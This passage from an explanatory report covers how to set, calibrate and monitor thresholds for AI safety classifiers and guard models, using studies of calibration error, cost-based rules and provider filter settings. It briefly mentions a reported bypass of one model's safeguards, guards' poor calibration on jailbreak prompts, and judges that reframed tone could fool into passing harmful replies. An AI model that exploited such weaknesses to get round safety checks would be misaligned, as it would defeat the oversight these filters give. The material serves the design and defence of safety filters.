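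Claude and GPT-4o have repeated entries because they gave few distinct scores. Across all the emails, Claude gave only 11 and GPT-4o only 10, while BERT gave 1,176. Moving a threshold changes which emails are flagged only when it crosses one of these scores, so no threshold gives GPT-4o a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. A guard model that computes its score from logits mostly avoids this problem.

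### Weighing the two errors

If someone can put a cost on each kind of error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging costs no more than letting it through when

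(1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities.

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001, and the filter should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Blocking many harmless requests can therefore be sensible, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of this kind.

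Fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. If a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 999, as before, but a needless switch to the weaker model does only 0.2, the best threshold drops from 1 in 1,000 to 0.2 / 999.2, or about 1 in 5,000. A company that adds fallback without lowering its threshold will let through requests that it would do better to reroute.

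This calculation assumes that a correct flag costs nothing. With fallback that isn't quite true, because the weaker model may still give a harmful request some help. If that remaining harm costs C_R, the rule becomes

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_R).

If the weaker model does about half the damage, so that C_R is 500, the best threshold rises again to about 1 in 2,500. If it does as much damage as the stronger one, the threshold reaches 1 and rerouting has no benefit. Fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold only to the extent that the weaker model is less dangerous.

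### Fixing the false positive rate first

Companies can rarely apply the cost rule directly. Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a miss that helps someone build a weapon, and the rule works only if the classifier's score is a true probability, an assumption the next section examines.

Companies usually avoid both problems by deciding what share of harmless requests they can tolerate flagging, running the classifier on a large sample of ordinary traffic, and choosing the lowest threshold that stays within that share. With 100,000 harmless conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold can go down until the filter flags 100 of them. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, so this threshold also gives the highest recall the classifier can reach within that limit. Harmless traffic is plentiful and real attacks are scarce, so it helps that the company needs examples of attacks only to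 measure that recall.

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, both refusal rates given earlier are below 0.1%, but the older pair of classifiers refused nearly twice as often as the exchange classifier. A threshold chosen to produce a given refusal rate on one dataset therefore produces only roughly the same rate on another.

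False alarms do little harm in the first stage of the team's two-classifier cascade, so they instead set that threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

A third option is to fix precision. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict from a prompt what a model would do, such as refuse. They used the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions on held-out data were right. On a mix of malicious and harmless prompts, about 83% of the probe's predictions met the threshold, and more than 90% of those were right. This approach suits a task where both outcomes are common. A safety filter's precision changes with the base rate of attacks, so a threshold tuned for precision on a test set that is half attacks could perform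 very differently on live traffic.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

A threshold that allows 0.1% false positives on one sample may allow more on the next. Conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any scoring system, corrects for this. The company collects n harmless examples that it did not use to train the classifier, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate a, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

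k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The filter flags only scores above the cut-off.

If a new harmless request comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above the k-th smallest score is at most (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1), and k is chosen to keep this bound at or below a. With 2,000 examples and a target of 1%, k is 1,981, and the bound is 20/2,001, just under 1%. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

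Very low targets need a lot of data. For a target of 0.05%, the formula gives no usable cut-off with fewer than 1,999 examples. With exactly 1,999, the cut-off is the highest score, so one odd conversation would determine it.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that a company might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A real company has only one set. If many companies each drew 2,000 examples and aimed for 1%, nearly half would end up with a true rate somewhat above 1%. Bates and colleagues developed stricter methods that hold for a chosen share of companies, such as 95%. For a single target fixed in advance, a company with 2,000 examples can use the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th-highest and have at least 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1%. The average rate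 then falls to about 0.65%, but the filter misses more harmful requests.

Bista and colleagues compared conformal calibration with the ordinary method of tuning the threshold on a validation set, with a target of 1% false positives. On Claude's scores, the ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and the conformal one flagged 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. On GPT-4o's scores, false positives fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the team considers too low to use. On BERT's scores, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

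The Claude result probably has more to do with tied scores than with conformal statistics. With 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, chance alone would almost never turn a 1% rate into 4%. More likely, the ordinary threshold fell on a score shared by many emails, and the filter flagged all of them. An engineer who counted the ties would have chosen a threshold close to the conformal one. Bista and colleagues note that conformal calibration doesn't improve the classifier's ranking and only selects a point on the same curve. Finer scores did help. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs instead of using one raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false positives steady at about 0.5%.

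The calibration examples also have to be harmless. Unnoticed attacks among them tend to have high scores, which push the cut-off up. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), such contamination often makes the false positive rate much lower than intended and reduces the power to detect real outliers. Safety filters use such low target rates that a handful of mislabelled examples can have this effect. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, the cut-off is the 10th-highest score. If five of the nine scores above it belong to unnoticed attacks, the filter will flag only about half as many harmless requests as the company was willing to accept, and it will miss attacks that it could have caught.

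Removing every doubtful example has the opposite effect, making the cut-off too low, so the filter raises more false alarms than the target allows. Examples that reviewers or an automatic system have confirmed as harmless are not a random sample of harmless traffic, and the ones left out are probably those that look most like attacks.

### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter appears accurate, with 95% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.05%. The filter flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.0005 × 9,999,900). Its precision is therefore 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%, which means it wrongly flags about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches.

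Low precision alone doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. Compared with no filter at all, this one is worth having if a miss does more harm than about 53 false alarms, which is more plausible for weapons than for rude language. But choosing a threshold also requires comparing it with the next one along the curve. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 97% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The filter would catch two more harmful requests and flag about 45,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each extra catch. A company could reasonably accept the original filter and reject this change.

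The same comparison gives the best point on a smooth curve. With base rate b, false positive rate f and recall r, the average cost per request is

b · (1 − r) · C_FN + (1 − b) · f · C_FP.

This is lowest where the slope of the curve, the recall gained per unit of extra false positives, equals

(1 − b) · C_FP / (b · C_FN).

When harm is rarer, the required slope is steeper, so the standard for flagging should be stricter. Two companies that use the same classifier and agree on how bad each kind of error is should therefore choose different thresholds if one serves schools and the other attracts attackers.

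If people review the flags, their time also limits how many the filter can raise. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, where a false positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts and a rate of 1.5% sends 750. They suggest using several thresholds, each with its own action. The system clears most messages automatically, sends suspicious ones to an analyst or a specialist, and automatically blocks only those that score as more suspicious than 99.5% of legitimate mail. This is consistent with the cost rule, because a needless review does less harm than a needless block and so justifies a lower threshold.

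### Flags over a whole session

Users notice how often a filter interrupts their work, and a low rate per message can add up. If a filter flags 0.1% of harmless turns and each turn is independent, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 50 turns is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

About one session in 20 would be interrupted. To keep interruptions to 0.1% of sessions, the company would have to lower the rate per turn to about 0.002%.

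Turns in a real conversation are not independent. People stay on a subject, so someone whose first question about enzymes triggers the filter will probably ask more questions about them. Classifiers that take the whole conversation as input also process the earlier messages again at every turn. Flags therefore cluster in certain sessions. With a rate of 0.1% per turn, the share of 50-turn sessions with at least one flag can range from 0.1%, if every turn is flagged in each affected session, to 5%, if no session has more than one flag. Assuming independence gives 4.9%, which is close to the maximum, and the true share is probably well below it.

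But clustering also means that the average flag rate describes few users well. Most users may never see a flag. If the filter flags 2% of a security engineer's ordinary questions, and turns are independent, about 64% of that engineer's 50-turn sessions would be interrupted. A company that tunes its threshold on all traffic combined can therefore meet its target while the filter is barely usable for one profession. It could detect this by checking the rate separately for each subject, and by session as well as by message.

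### The settings that providers offer

The large cloud providers let customers choose the threshold for common categories such as hate speech and sexual content, but only from a few named levels.

Google rates content as having a negligible, low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, and the customer decides which levels to block in each category. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of "the model's inherent safety". Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. The default was stricter in mid-2024, when Google blocked content rated medium or high. By late 2025, the default for newer stable models was Google's "Block none" setting.

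Microsoft's Azure service grades content by severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default filter blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm content of medium or high severity. Customers can make the filter stricter or looser, separately for prompts and responses, but need approval to turn it off. For image generation, the default also blocks low-severity content. Developers using the generative models built into Windows can tighten the default but not loosen it.

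Amazon's Bedrock service filters content by the classifier's confidence that it is harmful, so the threshold is effectively a probability cutoff. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines four strengths, from "None", which blocks nothing, to "High", which blocks everything classified as harmful with even low confidence. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* explains that customers set the strength for each category and can have the guardrail detect content without blocking it. The defaults in the Amazon console are medium for harmful content and high for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, a company that sells tools for managing cloud accounts.

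| Service | Default | Cuts on | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Off | Probability | Yes, except for core harms |
| Azure, text | Blocks medium severity and above | Severity | Only with approval |
| Azure, image generation | Blocks low severity and above | Severity | Only with approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Medium strength in the console | Confidence | Yes |

A filter's threshold can apply to the probability that a text is unsafe or to its severity, and the choice affects what gets through. A probability threshold blocks a mild insult if the classifier gives it a high probability of being unsafe, and passes a possible death threat if that probability is low. A severity threshold tends to block the threat and pass the insult. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people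 would consider the second sentence more severe. The cost rule needs both probability and severity, because severity largely determines how much harm a miss does.

Google sells the same models through its cloud platform, where the API's filter by default uses both the probability that content is harmful and the severity of the harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that this filter blocks content if either measure reaches the chosen level. The filter doesn't weigh the two against each other, so it still blocks content that is very severe but very unlikely to be harmful. The cloud platform's web console uses only probability, so a customer who tests "block only high" there and then uses the same setting through the API may see different results.

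The names of the levels can also mislead. On Azure, a "Low" threshold is the strictest setting because it blocks content of low severity and above, while on Bedrock, "Low" strength is the loosest setting that blocks anything. A table in Microsoft's guide to severity levels calls "Low" the least restrictive threshold and "High" the most restrictive, which contradicts the same table's description of how they work.

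None of these settings corresponds to a false positive rate. A customer who wants to flag at most 0.1% of harmless requests has to measure the rate at each level on its own traffic and pick the strictest level that stays within that limit. Bedrock's detection-only mode is useful for measuring this. On Azure, the equivalent mode for the four harm categories requires the same approval as turning the filter off.

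### Who should decide?

For weapons and cyberattacks, the company that develops the model sets the threshold, and the businesses that deploy the model can at most apply for special access. People disagree about whether this division of control is right and whether governments should have a say.

The argument for letting the deployer choose the threshold is that it knows the setting. Google gives the example of a developer of video game dialogue, who may reasonably allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. The deployer also knows its own base rate and loses customers when the filter is wrong, so it has good information about two of the quantities in the cost rule. If it can't control the filter, it may have only clumsy remedies. Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, advised a customer troubled by false positives to apply for permission to disable content filtering,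 which was open only to enterprise customers. Mohanty also suggested testing GPT 5.1 or 5.2 because the restrictions seemed tighter on GPT 5.4, so a business that followed this advice would be choosing its model by how strict the filter is.

Deployers may choose a poor threshold because they don't bear all the harm from a miss. If a chatbot insults a customer, the business that runs it suffers. If it helps someone make a pathogen, almost all the harm falls on other people, so a deployer that considered only harm to itself would set the threshold too high. Attackers would also look for the most permissive deployer, so one careless business could undo the caution of the rest. Model developers see attacks across all their customers and can respond for everyone at once. These are strong reasons not to let deployers set thresholds for the most dangerous categories, but they don't apply to swearing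 or fictional violence.

A similar objection applies to the model developer, which suffers only part of the harm from a miss and competes with rivals whose filters may be less annoying. This is the main argument for involving governments, which can act for the people who would be harmed and hold competing companies to the same standard. Anthropic itself wants rules for jailbreaks and model releases "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

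In its most direct intervention so far, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, but did not set a threshold. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that also flags harmless coding requests more often. The episode supports the worry that state pressure tends to make filters stricter, because officials hear about a bypass but rarely about the thousands of harmless requests that a stricter filter blocks.

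A legal threshold expressed as a score would not work well, because a score of 0.5 means different things for different classifiers, and its meaning can change again when a classifier is retrained. A regulator could instead limit the result, for example by requiring that independent testers fail to get dangerous help within a given amount of effort, and that companies publish how many harmless requests they block. Parts of this already exist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Anthropic's safeguards before and after the June change, and Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would give companies and governments a shared way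 to estimate the harm from a miss, which is the hardest quantity in the cost rule to measure.

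## Can a guard model's score be read as a probability?

A guard model's score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Most guard models that researchers have tested are not well calibrated. They are usually overconfident, which means they are wrong more often than their scores imply. A simple correction can help if the company has labelled examples that resemble its own traffic.

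### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually work with confidence, the probability a model gives to whichever label it chose. A score of 0.03 therefore means "safe" with a confidence of 0.97. If ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one and p̂ the confidence, perfect calibration means that

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p.

No test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.83 to check whether 83% of them are correct, so researchers group predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.9 and 1. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. The bars follow the diagonal if the model is calibrated and fall below it if the model is overconfident.

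Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With N predictions in total and n_m in bin m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over all bins.

Suppose a bin holds 100 of a test set's 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95, and 80 of the 100 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, so the bin adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, to the ECE.

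Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But an overall ECE can hide large differences between harmful and harmless texts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones because it wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts. ECE also partly reflects accuracy. If a model's confidence is always close to 1, its ECE is close to its error rate.

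### The 2024 evidence

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 public test sets. Six could judge both prompts and responses: the first three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis Guard, and WildGuard. MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project could judge only responses.

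WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%, but the team considers anything above 10% poor. ECE also varied widely between test sets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on a set of plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

On one set of prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%. The Aegis models and MD-Judge had less extreme confidence scores. The three Llama Guard models mostly erred towards "safe". On ToxicChat, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the toxic prompts and flagged only 5% of the harmless ones.

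Jailbreak prompts made calibration much worse. ECE on a set of such prompts ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the first Llama Guard. The same six guards were better calibrated on the responses to these prompts, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. ECE was no higher for the longest attacks than for the shortest, so length did not explain the problem.

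Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, possibly because Meta had trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models. But WildGuard's ECE also varied, from 9.2% to 37.3%, even though its training responses came from a wider range of models. These figures are rough because each group had only 33 to 69 responses. With so few predictions per bin, even a calibrated model can have a sizeable ECE by chance.

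### Do newer guards do better?

Later studies also find overconfidence, though not in every guard. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table gives results for six of them, along with the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 100.

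| Guard model | Average ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8 billion parameters) | 8.8% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 9.5% | 87.3 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 10.9% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 12.7% | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict mode | 13.8% | 94.1 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 16.1% | 71.8 |

Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than its predecessor, so calibration does not always improve with newer guards. Most of these averages are lower than those from 2024, but that is weak evidence of progress because the two studies also report different values for the same guards. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.7% and 8.0%. The teams may have got different results because they prepared the data or calculated confidence differently. ECE figures are therefore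 most useful for comparing guards within one study.

The choice of mode can also affect the measured ECE. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation set, using strict mode. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5% for the same guard on the same set, along with a much higher F1 score, which suggests that its evaluation treated "controversial" texts as safe.

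Unfamiliar formats are a bigger problem. Pham and colleagues tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on policies supplied at run time. Every open guard they compared with their own had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of three such test sets. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 6.3% on ToxicChat but 49.2% on the agent logs, where it also missed most of the harm.

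Some guards that reason before they answer give scores that are almost useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined one that judges text and images. After the guard wrote out its reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which gives its score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, so severe overconfidence is avoidable.

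Developers could easily report calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that standard calibration measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each example, and that most benchmarks already provide both.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the gap between a guard's two logits by a constant, T:

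corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)/T)).

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which makes the guard less confident. In the bin described earlier, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94, and the actual accuracy of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of 1.39. A T of about 2.1 would therefore correct that bin. Scores of exactly 0.5 do not change, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as before.

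To find T, an engineer collects labelled examples held out of the guard's training data and records the guard's logits on them. A program then searches for the T that gives the lowest binary cross-entropy, the same penalty Anthropic used to train its output classifier. The guard uses that T on all new texts.

The improvement depends heavily on the examples used to fit T. Liu and colleagues had no separate tuning data for most of their test sets, so they fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that value throughout. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and rose for MD-Judge. Average ECE on prompts barely changed for most guards. When they instead fitted T on 100 examples from the same collection as one of the test sets, Llama Guard's ECE on that test set's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% when T came from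 XSTest.

Hu fitted T for each general-purpose model on half of the test items and measured ECE on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident these models were. The correction also reduced the ECE of Na's guard from 4.3% to 1.5%.

A single temperature T may not work for formats that the tuning examples don't represent. On the three test sets with unfamiliar formats, a version of UniGuard without calibration had an average ECE of about 30%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 18.5%, and training the guard to be calibrated reduced it to 7.9%. For that training, Pham and colleagues wrote each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. They penalised the guard when its confidence on one version differed from the average probability it gave the correct label on the others, with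 a larger penalty for overconfidence.

Training a guard to treat paraphrases alike can also improve its calibration, even if that isn't the aim. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the calibration of guards trained this way was as good as or better than that of the original guards after temperature scaling.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It tries to measure and remove a guard's general lean towards one label:

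1. Give the guard its usual instructions with an empty message, such as a single space.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe".
3. For each real text, divide the guard's two probabilities by the ones for the empty message.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Llama Guard 3 gives an empty prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe and a 0.095 probability of being unsafe. Suppose it gives a real prompt a 0.20 probability of being unsafe. The correction divides each of the real prompt's probabilities by the matching one for the empty prompt, which gives 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.105 for "unsafe" and 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.884 for "safe". The corrected unsafe score is 2.105 / (2.105 + 0.884) = 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. In effect, the correction lowers the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.095.

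In tests by Liu and colleagues, contextual calibration reduced average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by up to 2.9 points. For the sixth, WildGuard, average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. It gives an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowered its effective threshold to 0.005. On responses, contextual calibration increased ECE for seven of the nine guards.

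The improvement on jailbreak prompts was larger. For example, Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 59.6% to 35.0%. This may be because the correction moved scores towards "unsafe", which usually helps on a set made up of attacks. Results for the more defensive Aegis model support this explanation. It leans towards "unsafe" on an empty prompt, so the correction moved its scores towards "safe", and its ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

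The method also has a conceptual weakness because it treats an empty message as neutral when it is actually harmless. A guard that gives it a high safety score may therefore be right. A company with labelled examples can avoid this assumption with Platt scaling, which fits both a scale and a shift for the logits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is the special case with no shift.

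### Why recalibration doesn't improve detection

Let g be any correction that always gives a higher score a higher corrected score. Then for any score s and threshold t,

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t).

If a correction g preserves the order of the scores, a filter that uses corrected scores with the threshold g(t) flags the same texts as the original filter did with the threshold t. Its recall and false positive rate are the same for every t, so the ROC curve doesn't change. With two labels, temperature scaling divides the logit gap by a constant and contextual calibration adds a constant to it, so both preserve the order. A company that adopts such a correction has to convert its threshold to keep flagging the same texts. With temperature scaling at T = 2, a threshold of 0.15 becomes about 0.30.

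A guard can therefore rank texts well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If it scored every harmless text at 0.90 and every harmful one at 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 would separate them perfectly, although the scores would be poor probabilities. If it scored every text at 0.5 on a test set that was half harmful, it would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. In the table from Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has only the fifth-lowest ECE.

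Hu found a similar split between two ways of getting a confidence score from the same model. For all six general-purpose models, asking the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 gave a lower ECE than using its token probabilities, but the token probabilities were better at identifying likely mistakes.

Recalibration also can't separate tied scores, such as those of the reasoning guard that Na examined.

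### When calibration matters

A company that sets its threshold by measuring false positives on its own traffic doesn't need calibrated scores, because this method uses only the order of the scores. The cost rule does need calibrated scores. If it sets the threshold at 0.01, but 5% of the texts scored just below that are harmful, the filter will let through texts it should block.

Scores that are calibrated on a test set can still be far too high for live traffic, because many test sets are about half harmful. Lek and colleagues state this assumption openly: LLaDA-Guard's score equals a probability only if harmful and harmless texts are equally common. To adjust a score s from a balanced test set to a base rate b, convert it to odds and multiply:

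new odds = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b).

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the adjusted odds are 19 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.019, which is a probability of 1.9%. A score of 0.999 becomes a probability of 50%. This calculation assumes that the harmful and harmless texts in live traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test set. A company that used the cost rule without this adjustment would block much more than it intended.

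Calibration also matters when a system combines classifiers. In the earlier cascade example, a probe's logit of 2 and a classifier's logit of −3 combined to give a probability of 0.44. Suppose the classifier was overconfident and its logit should have been −1.5. The combined logit would then be 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.425, a probability of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the exchange at 0.60 but allow it at 0.44, so the overconfidence would cause an error if the exchange was harmful. Engineers can compensate by choosing the weights on labelled data, but only if the overconfidence is about the same across inputs.

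How much calibration matters for human review depends on how the system chooses cases. If reviewers always take the least confident half, only the order of the scores matters. Hu found that this reduced the error rate on the remaining cases from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B, even though OLMo had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). If reviewers instead take every case with a confidence below 0.9, an overconfident guard will send them too few cases, and they will never see many of its mistakes.

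### How reliable are the labels?

Every ECE figure depends on the labels in the test set, and people often disagree about what is harmful. If six out of ten careful reviewers would call a text harmful, 0.6 may be the best score, but most test sets have only the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Some tests also leave out the difficult cases. In one collection Hu used, people had rated statements from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and dropped the 3s. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the texts on which a good guard should be least certain.

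Hu also had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. The models' overall agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the Aegis test set it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests some Aegis labels don't fit the policy the models were applying. However, the sample had only 25 Aegis items, and two language models can make the same mistake.

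Human checks also find labelling errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 145 model replies from a public collection of jailbreak attempts, and their labels matched the collection's on 133 (91.7%). The sample included many replies on which automatic judges had been inconsistent, so the error rate in the whole collection may be lower.

Even a modest error rate in the labels affects ECE. Suppose a guard is always right, with a confidence of 99%, but 8% of the labels are wrong. The guard will appear 92% accurate, and its ECE will be about 7%. Part of the 9% to 16% in the table above could therefore come from the labels instead of the guards.

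Many studies use automatic judges, often language models, to label replies because human labelling is slow. Zhou and colleagues compared eight judges on 600 replies, and all eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. One judge was a simple keyword matcher, which made full agreement less likely.

The team then changed the tone and framing around each reply but left the reply itself unchanged. Most judges rarely changed their verdicts, but a few, including a guard model that companies use in production, did so often enough to pass a substantial share of harmful replies as safe. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was not measurably affected, as its verdicts changed no more often than when it judged the same text twice. Shorter instructions that asked only about harmful content made one affected model about ten times less likely to make the most common of these errors. For the worst-affected judges,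 most of the wrong verdicts persisted when the team repeated the test, so a judge can give the same answer each time and still be wrong.

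## Why does a filter stop behaving as it was tuned?

A filter's threshold is a fixed number, but the errors it produces depend on things that keep changing after launch. These can include the share of harmful requests, the kinds of text people send, the policy, attackers' tactics, the main model behind the filter and the classifier itself. The result is calibration drift, in which a given score no longer means what it meant at launch, so the same threshold produces different errors.

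### A change in the base rate

Harmful requests may become rarer but otherwise look the same, perhaps because a product tested on security researchers opens to the general public. The filter's recall and false positive rate then stay the same, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls. A change in the share of flags that reviewers confirm is therefore a sign that the base rate has changed, provided that texts already known to be harmful or harmless still get the same scores.

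The probability behind each score changes too. By Bayes' rule, with base rate b,

odds that a request with score s is harmful = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless) × b / (1 − b).

The first fraction compares how often harmful and harmless requests get this score, which doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores were calibrated at an old base rate b₀, the odds at that time were s / (1 − s). Dividing the equation for the new base rate b₁ by the one for b₀ removes the first fraction and leaves

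new odds = s / (1 − s) × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)].

The corrected odds are the score's odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. The correction for balanced test sets in the last section is the case where b₀ is 0.5.

If a filter was calibrated at a base rate of 1% and the base rate is now 0.01%, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 1%. The score's odds are 1, and multiplying them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, (0.0001 / 0.9999) / (0.01 / 0.99), gives corrected odds of 0.0099. With the same correction, a score of 0.9 means about 8%, and a score of 0.99 means slightly less than 50%.

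A company that uses the cost rule has to move its threshold to match. If it wants to flag everything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, it must raise the threshold on the old score from 0.01 to about 0.5. If it leaves the threshold at 0.01, it will flag requests that have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

The company can estimate the new base rate from the flag rate without labelling anything. With flag rate q, recall r and false positive rate f,

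q = b·r + (1 − b)·f, so b = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the simplest form of black box shift estimation, one of the methods reviewed in *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of drift in toxicity filters. The method works poorly when harm is very rare. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01%, recall is 90%, and the company believes its false positive rate is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%. That small error roughly doubles the estimated base rate, to 0.021%.

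### New languages, longer inputs and agents

A filter's overall false positive rate is an average over different kinds of traffic, so it changes when the mix changes. If the rate is 0.1% in English and 2% in a newly supported language, the overall rate nearly doubles, to 0.195%, once 5% of harmless traffic is in the new language. This kind of change in errors is concentrated in one language, input length or format, so a company that tracks only the overall rate may notice the increase without finding its source.

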